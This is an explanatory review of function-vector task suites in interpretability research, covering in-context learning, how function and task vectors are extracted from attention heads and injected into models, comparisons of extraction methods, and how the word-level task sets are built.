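# Function-vector task suites: measuring what language models learn from demonstrations

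## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer that matter here

A function-vector task suite is a collection of small tasks that researchers use to study how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Most of the tasks involve single words, such as giving the capital of a country, forming a plural, or picking the first item from a list. The name comes from the function vector, a list of numbers that researchers compute from the model's internal state while it processes the examples. When researchers add this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt without examples, the model often does the task anyway.

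Opposites make a good first case. Suppose the prompt is

> good → bad, early → late, full →

A language model continues text, and the continuation that fits here is "empty". The prompt does not include the task's name or the word "empty", so the model cannot copy the answer. It has to infer from two pairs that the word after the arrow is an opposite, not a synonym or a translation, and then apply that rule to a word that neither pair contains. Two pairs are limited evidence. Both outputs are one letter shorter than their inputs, so the pairs also fit the rule "a related word with one letter fewer", which "empty" breaks.

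In-context learning means performing a task inferred from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

### Prompts and predictions

A demonstration is an input followed by its correct output. The query is the last input, whose output is missing. A few-shot prompt puts some demonstrations before the query, and a zero-shot prompt contains only the query, which is "full →" in the example above. The template is the fixed wording and punctuation around inputs and outputs. The example above uses an arrow, while Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output.

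*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that made these terms common, used "zero-shot" more loosely than function-vector work does. It introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it with as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100), with one, and with none. The prompts without demonstrations still contained an instruction in plain language, such as a request to translate. A zero-shot prompt in function-vector work contains no instruction, so nothing in it indicates the task, and models score poorly. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, answered 5.5% of these queries correctly on six tasks, even though they had kept only queries that it answered correctly after ten demonstrations.

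They also used a shuffled-label prompt, a few-shot prompt in which they randomly reassigned the outputs among the inputs, so that "good" might stand next to "late". The pairs no longer show the task, yet GPT-J still got 39.1% of the same queries right. Presumably the shuffled outputs still show what sort of word should come next, such as a capital city or a French word, and for some inputs that is most of what the model needs. So demonstrations supply at least two things, the kind of answer and the rule that links it to the input, and shuffling the labels removes only the rule.

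"Learning" may not be the right word for any of this. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. For opposites, recognition seems more likely. "Full" and "empty" appear together many times in training data that covers a large part of the written web, so the demonstrations mainly have to show which of many familiar relations is wanted.

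A second ambiguity, which has caused more trouble, is whether in-context learning refers to few-shot accuracy or to a drop in loss. Loss is high when a model gave low probability to the token that came next. Atkinson and Harsha (2024), in a set of course notes titled *In-context Learning*, define in-context learning as loss that falls as task examples accumulate in the prompt. An influential earlier measure compared the loss at the 500th token of ordinary text with the loss at the 50th, without any task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this loss difference mostly does not track few-shot accuracy. Disabling the model components that matter most for function vectors cut few-shot accuracy sharply but changed the loss difference much less. Disabling induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token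 and promote whatever followed it, had roughly the opposite effect. Work on function vectors uses the few-shot sense.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 of them for GPT-J. Given a prompt $p$, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, $f(p)[y]$ is the probability of token $y$ after prompt $p$, and a few-shot prompt with $N$ demonstrations is

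$$p = [(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_q]$$

where $x_q$ is the query. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, define a task as a mapping $g$ from inputs to outputs, which makes $g(x_q)$ the correct answer. The model's predicted answer is the single most probable next token. If "empty" gets probability 0.30 after "full →" and every other token gets less, the prediction counts as correct, and it would count exactly the same at 0.95. Accuracy on a task is then the share of queries for which the prediction matches.

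### The residual stream, layers and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the resulting vector at the last position into next-token probabilities. GPT-J has 28 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

The way of describing a transformer that function-vector research relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the vector at each token position as a running total, the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result. At the last token of the prompt, layer $\ell$ does this:

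$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token position separately. Each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, and GPT-J has 16 heads per layer. The equation shows what a layer adds to the stream, but not the order in which the layer computes those terms. In many models the MLP runs after the heads and takes their output as part of its input, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in *Formulation*.

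Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes an attention weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. The parameters that determine which positions a head draws on are separate from those that determine what it draws from them.

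In the antonym prompt, the model has to form its prediction at the last arrow. The vector at that position starts out as just the vector for an arrow. An MLP can transform it but cannot bring in information from other positions, so anything the arrow's residual stream gains about "full", or about the pairs before it, must come through attention heads. This is why Todd and colleagues searched only the heads for a task representation. The ten heads that mattered most in GPT-J draw mainly on the output words of the demonstrations, which here would be "bad" and "late".

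Because every step is an addition, the stream at the end of GPT-J is the sum of 477 vectors, each 4,096 numbers long: the starting vector, 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs. A researcher can isolate one head's output and examine it or insert it somewhere else. The terms are not fully independent, since a head in layer 12 computes its output from a stream that already contains what layers 1 to 11 added, so changing an early term also changes later ones.

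### Reading and changing an activation

An activation is any of these intermediate vectors, such as a head's output or the whole stream after some layer. Researchers read an activation by running the model on a prompt and saving the vector. They change one by replacing the vector partway through a run and letting the remaining layers continue from the replacement. This leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't affect later runs. Both operations require access to the model's internals, so the research uses models whose weights are public.

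A preliminary experiment by Todd and colleagues involved both reading and changing the residual stream. They ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts, saved the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and averaged the saved vectors. Then they ran the model on zero-shot prompts with new words and added the average to the stream at the same layer. GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The change in its answers is evidence that the vector affects the output. Reading alone could have shown only that the vector differs between antonym prompts and, say, translation prompts, and that difference might not influence the output.

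Researchers can inject a vector by adding it to an activation or by substituting it for the activation. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) replaced the residual stream at one layer of a zero-shot run with a vector from a demonstration prompt. Researchers also change activations to remove information. To disable a head, Yin and Steinhardt replaced its output with its average over many tasks, which removes task-specific information but still gives later layers the kind of input they usually receive.

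### Testing a model and testing a vector

Researchers can use a list of antonym pairs for two different tests. The first measures whether the model performs the task when demonstrations precede the query, which requires no access to the model's internals. The second measures whether a vector extracted from demonstration prompts makes the model perform the task without demonstrations. Both tests produce an accuracy between 0 and 1 on the same task, often for the same model, so it is easy to mistake one result for the other.

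Hendel and colleagues reported both for every task, along with the accuracy on the bare query. Averaged over tasks, injection kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave, in all seven models they tried. Individual tasks were much less tidy:

| Task and model | Query alone | Query with injected vector | Query after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, LLaMA 13B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
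| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Next letter of the alphabet, GPT-J | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| First item of a list, LLaMA 7B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The antonym vector works as hoped. Pythia 2.8B can translate into Spanish from demonstrations, so its score of 0.26 with the injected vector reflects the vector, or where and how it was injected, rather than the model's ability to translate. On the next-letter task, the model scored higher with the vector than with the demonstrations the vector came from. On the list task, LLaMA 7B scored 0.98 with the vector, but it scored 0.87 with neither the vector nor demonstrations, so the vector added only 0.11.

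The two tests are related. Todd and colleagues stress on their project page that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has and does not perform the task itself. No vector will extract the capital of Mongolia from a model that never learned it. But even a model that does a task perfectly from demonstrations could have a low vector score, if the information about the task sits in several places or in a form that no single injected vector reproduces.

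Several later papers use the tasks only to test models. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained language models under different rules and compared their few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did much the same for models trained with and without synthetic text designed to encourage copying. Neither comparison involves injecting a vector. The tasks were first used to test vectors, but they also suit comparisons between models because they are short, need little compute and are easy to score.

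### Where the tasks come from

Two groups arrived at the idea independently and posted preprints on the same day in October 2023. Todd and colleagues, at Northeastern University, built a function vector by summing the average outputs of a few selected attention heads. They assembled more than 40 tasks to test how widely the method works, and tried it on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Hendel and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google, used 18 tasks and took the entire residual stream at one layer, which they called a task vector. That name was already in use for a direction in the space of a model's weights, and they acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. Later authors often mention the two methods together, but *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats them as alternative accounts of how a model encodes a task, since the first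 attributes the encoding to a small set of heads and the second considers only the resulting state.

Neither group set out to publish a benchmark, and no official one exists. "Function-vector evaluation suite" describes a family of task sets. Sabry and Belz refer to the Todd et al. "suite", but they use 19 tasks from it. Yin and Steinhardt use 37, and Şahin and colleagues use 26 plus eight translation tasks of their own. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses 12, on a dozen newer models, while *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses 12 tasks designed for that study. Two papers can both report an average "on the function-vector tasks" but share only some of their questions, so the averages cannot be compared without checking which tasks they include.

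## How a function vector is extracted from demonstrations

The simplest way to get a vector for a task is to take the layer average, as Todd and colleagues did in the antonym experiment above, where it produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. This vector is crude because it contains everything the prompts have in common at that point in the model, including traces of the template and the final colon. A zero-shot prompt in the same template already has those traces in its stream, so adding the average roughly doubles them, which may be one reason the score is modest.

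Across six tasks, layer averages raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%, while function vectors raised it to 57.5%. The gap was much smaller on shuffled-label prompts, where layer averages reached 79.5% and function vectors 90.8%. A function vector contains the outputs of a few attention heads and omits most of the residual stream. Most of the extraction procedure consists of finding those heads.

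### Scoring the heads

The procedure starts with each head's average output on a task. For a task $t$, Todd and colleagues collect a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and keep only prompts after which the model ranks the right answer first. They run the model on every prompt, save the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token, and take the mean:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

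The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging the head's outputs should mostly cancel out what it adds about any particular query and leave what the prompts share. The prompts share a template as well as a task, so a large average output does not show that a head matters for the task.

Shuffled-label prompts separate the two. After ten mismatched pairs, the model gives the right answer less probability than it would after ten correct ones. The researchers run the model on such a prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a single head's output at the last token replaced by that head's average from the correct prompts. The rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

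$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled-label prompt, $y_q$ is the correct answer to its query, and $:=$ marks the replacement. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In this case, the cause is the correct pairing of inputs with outputs, and the intermediate variable is the head.

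A shuffled-label prompt is a better starting point than a zero-shot prompt because it already indicates the kind of answer that the task needs, such as a French word, and has the same template and number of demonstrations as a correct prompt. The replacement therefore restores little besides the rule that links inputs to outputs. With a zero-shot prompt, a head could score well just by supplying the right kind of answer.

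The drawback is that the model can easily guess some answers even after mismatched pairs, which leaves little probability to restore. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The right answer had an average probability of 0.35 on shuffled antonym prompts and 0.28 on shuffled country-to-currency prompts, but only 0.04 on shuffled English-to-French prompts. They found that the ranking of heads was noisier on the tasks with easily guessed answers.

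A head's average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over prompts within each task, and then over tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE} = \frac{1}{T n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{t,i}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n$ is the number of shuffled-label prompts per task, and $e_{t,i}$ is the head's causal indirect effect on prompt $i$ of task $t$.

Todd and colleagues use 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. They include only abstractive tasks, those whose answer doesn't appear in the query. They also drop any task on which the model, given ten demonstrations, does no better than always giving the most common output. This leaves 18 tasks for GPT-J, or 450 prompts. Scoring each of the model's 448 heads on every prompt takes about 200,000 runs, but the resulting ranking is used for every task.

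### A worked example

Suppose there were only two tasks, with two shuffled-label prompts each. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Task and query | Right answer, unchanged run | Right answer, head A replaced | Right answer, head B replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, "full" | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Antonyms, "cheap" | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Capitals, "Kenya" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
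| Capitals, "Norway" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Head A's indirect effects on the antonym prompts are 0.08 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.05. On the capitals prompts they are 0.01 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.02. Head A's average indirect effect is the mean of these two task means, 0.035. Head B has task means of −0.005 and 0.01, so its average indirect effect is 0.0025, and it would rank far below head A.

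The inserted vector is head A's average output over correct prompts for the task being tested, so the antonym rows use antonym prompts and the capitals rows use capitals prompts. A high score therefore means that the head's output helps on several tasks when each task uses the average from its own prompts.

The largest average indirect effect of any head is about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Replacing the most influential head in GPT-J therefore raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. The effect is presumably this small partly because the other heads are still processing mismatched pairs.

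The decline from GPT-J to Llama 2 70B is weak evidence that larger models depend less on such heads. The 70B model has more than eleven times as many heads as GPT-J, so the same work could be divided among more of them. Each model's average also covers only the tasks that model can do, so the three averages may cover different tasks.

Scoring heads one at a time also has the weakness of ignoring how they interact, as Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. Two heads that help only in combination would both score near zero, so the vector would include neither.

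### From a ranking to a vector

Todd and colleagues take the highest-ranked heads as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and add up their average outputs on a task. The sum is the function vector for that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same set of heads, and only the averages differ. For example, GPT-J's antonym and capitals vectors come from the same ten heads. The justification is that the heads with large effects are fairly consistent across tasks. However, the ranking uses only abstractive tasks, so the vector for picking the first item of a list comes from heads chosen on a different kind of task.

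The shuffled-label prompts help to choose the heads, but their activations do not enter the function vector, and the formula subtracts no baseline. The vector can therefore still contain components unrelated to the task if the chosen heads produce them on every prompt in the template.

To decide how many heads to use, Todd and colleagues built vectors from increasing numbers of heads and measured GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with each vector on the 18 tasks. For most tasks the gains levelled off at around ten heads. A few kept improving beyond that, so ten is a compromise, and a low score on one task could partly reflect heads that the vector leaves out. For the larger models they scaled the number roughly with the total:

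| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the vector | Injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 11 of 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 14 of 40 |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 15 of 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 26 of 80 |

Nine of the ten heads the ranking selected in GPT-J are in layers 8 to 15, and one is in layer 24. Three of the ten also behave like induction heads. Todd and colleagues tested for this by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens and measuring how much of each head's attention went from a token's second occurrence to the token that had followed its first. This share was between 31% and 56% for the three heads. The other seven did not show the pattern strongly, although all ten attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs in a few-shot prompt.

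Injection is a single addition at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

It is a little odd to add the output of a head in layer 24 to the stream at layer 9, fifteen layers before that head normally acts. Todd and colleagues argue that nearby layers share a vector space, citing earlier evidence that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes little. They also tested adding each head's average output at its own layer instead. On GPT-J, this matched the single addition for most of the six tasks in the zero-shot setting, but did worse on English to French and better on the past tense.

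On Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues found that adding each vector at its own layer gave an average accuracy of 0.57, against 0.44 for adding one summed vector. They also multiplied the vectors by a constant before adding them, using ten in the layer-by-layer version. The original formula has no such constant, so the strength of the injection can also differ between papers.

### Other vectors for the same tasks

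Several other methods produce a vector that researchers inject in much the same way. The methods differ in what they average, whether they subtract a baseline, and where they inject the vector.

| Vector | Average | Baseline subtracted | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer average | Whole residual stream over correct prompts | None | Added at the same layer, last token |
| Function vector | Outputs of selected heads over correct prompts | None | Sum added at one layer, last token |
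| Task vector | None; whole residual stream from one prompt | None | Substituted at the same layer, last token |
| Mean-difference vector | Activations over prompts with the task | Average over contrasting prompts | Usually added at the layer it came from |
| Weighted head outputs | Outputs of all heads, with learned weights | None | One vector added at each layer |
| Directly learned vector | None; gradient descent sets every number | None | Added at any chosen layer and token |
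| Mean-field vector | Outputs of selected heads over task prompts | Each head's predicted average output in ordinary text | Sum added at one layer, last token |

Hendel and colleagues extract a task vector from a single demonstration prompt. They put an unrelated word, called a dummy query, in place of the real query and save the residual stream at the arrow that follows it. If they used the real query, the saved state could contain information about it, perhaps even its answer. They also tried blocking attention to the query, but that performed poorly. To apply the task vector, they run the model on the real query without demonstrations and substitute the saved state at the same layer, which they choose by accuracy on a separate development set.

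Yang and colleagues write the task vector as the state from the demonstration prompt minus the state from the bare query. Adding this vector to the bare query's state gives back the state from the demonstration prompt, so the result is the same as replacing the bare query's state directly.

Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each from a single prompt with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. An injected vector can also override the demonstrations in a prompt. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense of verbs and the vector came from demonstrations of "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the model performed the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases.

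**Mean-difference vectors** are common in work on steering models, where researchers add a vector to make a behaviour more or less likely. To compute one, they average activations over prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that do not. The subtraction removes anything the two sets share, such as the template. For the tasks here, correct and shuffled-label prompts would be a natural pair of sets, but a function vector uses the shuffled-label prompts only for choosing heads. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, in-context vectors, which uses the direction along which the differences in activations vary most (their first principal component).

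**Learned vectors.** Two 2025 methods learn their vectors by gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. Both papers abbreviate these vectors as "LTV", but the methods are quite different.

Saglam and colleagues keep the average head outputs and learn how much weight each should get, because they doubt that every head in a function vector contributes equally. Each layer gets its own vector:

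$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

GPT-J has 448 of these weights $\omega_{\ell j}$, one per head. The researchers train them on shuffled-label prompts to raise the probability of the right answer, keeping the model's own weights frozen. The original procedure uses such prompts only to rank heads. Training the weights this way removes the need to choose a number of heads or an injection layer. The researchers report gains on language tasks and on numerical functions, where they found that function vectors and in-context vectors both failed on prompts longer than those in the model's training.

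Yang and colleagues drop the head outputs as well. They start with a vector, add it to the residual stream on zero-shot prompts, and adjust all its numbers to raise the probability of the right answer. For antonyms they used 240 word pairs for training, 160 to decide when to stop, and another 400 for the test. They compared the result with function vectors and task vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging over three function-vector tasks (capitals, capitalisation and antonyms) and four text-classification data sets:

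| Injection | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, prompt with eight demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Demonstrations without any vector gave slightly under 80%, so the learned vector beats ordinary few-shot prompting. The two extracted vectors did worse here than in their original papers. Task vectors reached 37.8%, about half the few-shot accuracy, whereas those of Hendel and colleagues kept 80 to 90% of it. The gap may come partly from the different data sets and partly from the layer, since layer 16 is the middle of this model and Todd and colleagues inject a third of the way through. The choice of layer does not fully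 explain the gap, because the learned vector did best at every layer when Yang and colleagues tested them all.

The learned vector is clearly better for someone who just wants a model to do a task, but it is weaker evidence about in-context learning. Training finds a vector that makes the model give the right answers, whether or not the model forms anything like it when given demonstrations. An extracted vector comes from the model's processing of demonstrations, so even a mediocre score with one is some evidence of what the model computed from them.

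### Subtracting what a head usually does

The mean-field method of Adler and colleagues, from September 2026, changes both the choice of heads and the vector. It starts from the observation that a head adds something to the stream at a colon in any text, whether or not there is a task to infer. To estimate that usual contribution, they run the model on up to two million tokens of web text and record how much attention each head pays, on average, from a colon to every common kind of token. They combine these weights with the information the head typically takes from each kind of token. This gives a predicted average output at a colon, $\hat{z}_{\ell j}$, which they subtract from the head's average output on the task's few-shot prompts:

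$$r_{\ell j} = \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat{z}_{\ell j}$$

The method puts the heads with the longest difference vectors $r_{\ell j}$ into the set and injects the sum of those vectors. It needs no shuffled-label prompts and, once the statistics from web text have been computed, only one run of the model per few-shot prompt.

Choosing heads and building the vector are separate steps, so Adler and colleagues tested all four combinations of methods for the two steps on Gemma-2-2B. Each task had 60 word pairs. They extracted vectors from 20 pairs and tested them on the other 40, and repeated this for three splits. They always used ten heads and one summed vector. The table gives accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The first results column uses Todd and colleagues' approach, and the last uses the complete mean-field method.

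| Task | Heads by indirect effect, plain average | Heads by indirect effect, baseline subtracted | Heads by length of difference, plain average | Heads by length of difference, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
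| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The two complete methods score about the same averaged over the six tasks, at 0.38 and 0.39, but they fail on different tasks. The mean-field heads fail on capitals and currencies, and the indirect-effect heads with plain averages get no French translations right. Choosing heads by indirect effect and then subtracting the baseline gives the best average, 0.58. This combination does at least as well on every task as the same heads with plain averages, which suggests that the original function vectors contain something that interferes with the tasks, at least in this model.

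Some of the near-zero scores in the table depend on how the vector is injected. For the plain average from indirect-effect heads, adding each head's vector at its own layer raised the score on currencies from 0.07 to 0.53. A near-zero score is therefore poor evidence that the selected heads lack the information.

On GPT-J, the model for which the function-vector method was first worked out, subtracting a baseline made no measurable difference, though it had helped on Gemma-2-2B. Adler and colleagues used the ten published heads and a simpler baseline, each head's mean output at 241 colons in web text. Subtracting this baseline gives a mean-difference vector built from head outputs. On each task, all four combinations scored within a few points of each other, at roughly 0.85 on antonyms, 0.76 on capitals and 0.98 on the past tense. Ten heads chosen at random scored at most 0.01. Two models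 and a handful of tasks are too few to say which result is typical.

### Shared heads or separate heads for each task

A researcher could also rank the heads separately for each task, but the evidence so far suggests that this changes only a few of the heads selected. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-J's heads by indirect effect on one task at a time, they recovered seven of the ten shared heads for antonyms, eight for capitals and seven for the past tense. On Gemma-2-2B, the same head ranked first for all six tasks.

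The ranking criterion matters more in Gemma-2-2B. Ranking by indirect effect tended to select heads in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field method tended to select heads in layers 6 to 9, and its choices varied more between tasks. The two sets of ten heads shared only two or three. Two papers that describe "the function-vector heads" of a model may therefore mean largely different heads if they use different ranking criteria.

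### Which token the vector comes from

All the extraction methods above take activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether activations from other tokens also work, using task vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts alternate "Q:" and "A:". They saved the residual stream at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break before the "A", the "A" itself and the final colon, then substituted each saved state at the matching token of a zero-shot prompt. To make the comparison fair, they searched for the best layer separately for each token.

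Usable vectors appeared mainly at the colon just before the answer. Vectors from most other tokens did not reliably restore the task, even though those tokens' activations contained enough information for a simple linear classifier to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. The main findings also held for three Qwen3 models, and function vectors gave results consistent with those for task vectors.

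The difficulty may lie in what the activations at other tokens contain, rather than in whether the model can use a vector placed there. Yang and colleagues' learned vectors reached 78.4% when added at the fourth token of the prompt, though in a different model, so the comparison is indirect. The result also suggests that a state can identify a task without being able to make the model perform it.

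The number of demonstrations before the token also matters. Li and colleagues extracted vectors after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the vector improved with more demonstrations, roughly in step with the model's few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got much better at both with more demonstrations, but even after 32, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that one local vector may not capture or be able to restart.

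## What counts as a task and how a task suite is built

In function-vector research, a task maps each input to one correct output, and a model can work out the mapping from demonstrations. Naming a country's capital and counting the fruits in a list are both tasks. Writing a poem about a country is not, because no single poem is correct.

### When demonstrations identify a task

No finite set of demonstrations fits only one mapping. After "France → Paris" and "Japan → Tokyo", the rule could be the capital or the largest city, or something stranger, such as the capital for these two countries and "banana" for all others. A model can still answer because its training makes a few mappings far more likely candidates than the rest. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of likely candidates. The demonstrations settle the answer to a query $x_q$ if any two candidates $g$ and $g'$ that fit all of them agree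 on that query:

$$g(x_i) = g'(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for all } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad g(x_q) = g'(x_q)$$

If the only candidate rules are "capital" and "largest city", the pairs above determine the answer for Egypt, where both rules give Cairo, but not for Turkey, where the capital is Ankara and the largest city is Istanbul. Adding "Australia → Canberra" would rule out "largest city". Nobody can write out $\mathcal{G}$ for a real model, but the condition shows that ambiguity depends on the query as well as the demonstrations.

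Sometimes two rules agree on every item in a data set, so more demonstrations from it could not separate them. Todd and colleagues include tasks in which the model picks the one word of a given category from a list, such as the fruit in "horse, apple, wolf". The other words all come from a single different category, so "pick the fruit" and "pick the odd one out" always give the same answer. Under the definition they are a single task, since a mapping consists only of its inputs and outputs, and you can't tell from a high score which rule the model follows.

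Synonyms pose a different problem for the definition, because most words have several. The data set pairs "spirited" with "fiery", and a model that answers "lively" gets no credit. A low score could mean that the model did not infer the task, or that it gave good synonyms that weren't listed. Saglam and colleagues tested GPT-J on zero-shot prompts and counted every query, including those the model could not answer from demonstrations. With function vectors, accuracy was 35.2% on antonyms but only 2.7% on synonyms, barely above the 1.2% without a vector. Accuracy alone cannot show how much of the gap between antonyms and synonyms comes from marking unlisted synonyms wrong.

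Sentiment classification has the opposite problem, with only two possible outputs, "positive" and "negative". If both are equally common, two random demonstrations have the same label half the time, and then they also fit the rule "always give that label". With ten demonstrations, this happens in only one of 512 prompts on average. Guessing is also much easier than with capitals, provided that the model knows the two labels. It cannot tell from a film review alone that the answer should be "positive" rather than "good" or "four stars". In tests by Saglam and colleagues, GPT-J scored 0% on zero-shot sentiment queries both with and without a function vector. Random guessing between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so presumably the vector did not even get the model to use them.

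A model can also identify a task but be unable to do it. One of Todd and colleagues' tasks is to name the US state that contains a given national park, and more demonstrations won't help with a park the model has never learned about. Ability matters even when the task needs no obscure facts. Hendel and colleagues found that, after demonstrations, LLaMA 13B gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly 94% of the time but the previous letter only 50% of the time. Pairs such as "b → a" seem to identify their rule just as well as "a → b" does, so the model is probably worse at going backwards through the alphabet.

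### How Todd and colleagues built their suite

Todd and colleagues rank heads using abstractive tasks. They also have extractive tasks, whose answers appear in the query. Their published list has 24 abstractive and 13 extractive tasks, which the table groups by content.

| Type | Content | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractive | Word meaning | Antonym, synonym |
| Abstractive | Translation | English to French, German and Spanish |
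| Abstractive | Word form | Capitalise, capitalise first letter, lowercase first letter, past tense, plural |
| Abstractive | Sequence | Next item, previous item |
| Abstractive | Facts | Country to capital, country to currency, US national park to state, park to country, landmark to country, person to instrument, person to occupation, person to sport, product to company |
| Abstractive | Text classification and questions | Sentiment (SST-2), news topic (AG News), multiple choice (CommonsenseQA) |
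| Extractive | Position in a list | First, middle, last |
| Extractive | Category in a list | Adjective among verbs, verb among adjectives, animal among objects, colour among animals, concept among objects, object among concepts, fruit among animals |
| Extractive | Names in a sentence (CoNLL-2003) | Person, location, organisation |

The division is not fully consistent. Each CommonsenseQA query contains a question and five lettered options, and the correct output is a letter. The task is listed as abstractive even though that letter already appears in the query.

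About half of the tasks use existing data. The antonyms and synonyms come from a published collection of word pairs, the translations from bilingual dictionaries, and five of the fact tasks from an earlier study of how language models store relations. SST-2 contains film reviews labeled positive or negative, and Todd and colleagues used an existing subset of 1,167 complete sentences of at most ten words. AG News pairs the headline and opening sentences of an article with one of four topics. CoNLL-2003 is a standard test of finding names in text. The researchers kept only sentences with exactly one name of the required kind, so that each query had one correct answer.

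For several other tasks, Todd and colleagues asked ChatGPT for lists of words for the capitalisation tasks, countries with their capitals and currencies, verbs with their past tenses, and parks with their countries. They corrected the past tenses by hand and also checked the parks, because ChatGPT tended to invent them. They mention no such check for capitals or currencies. Mistakes there would lower the scores of models that know the right answer, though ChatGPT is unlikely to have made many mistakes with capitals.

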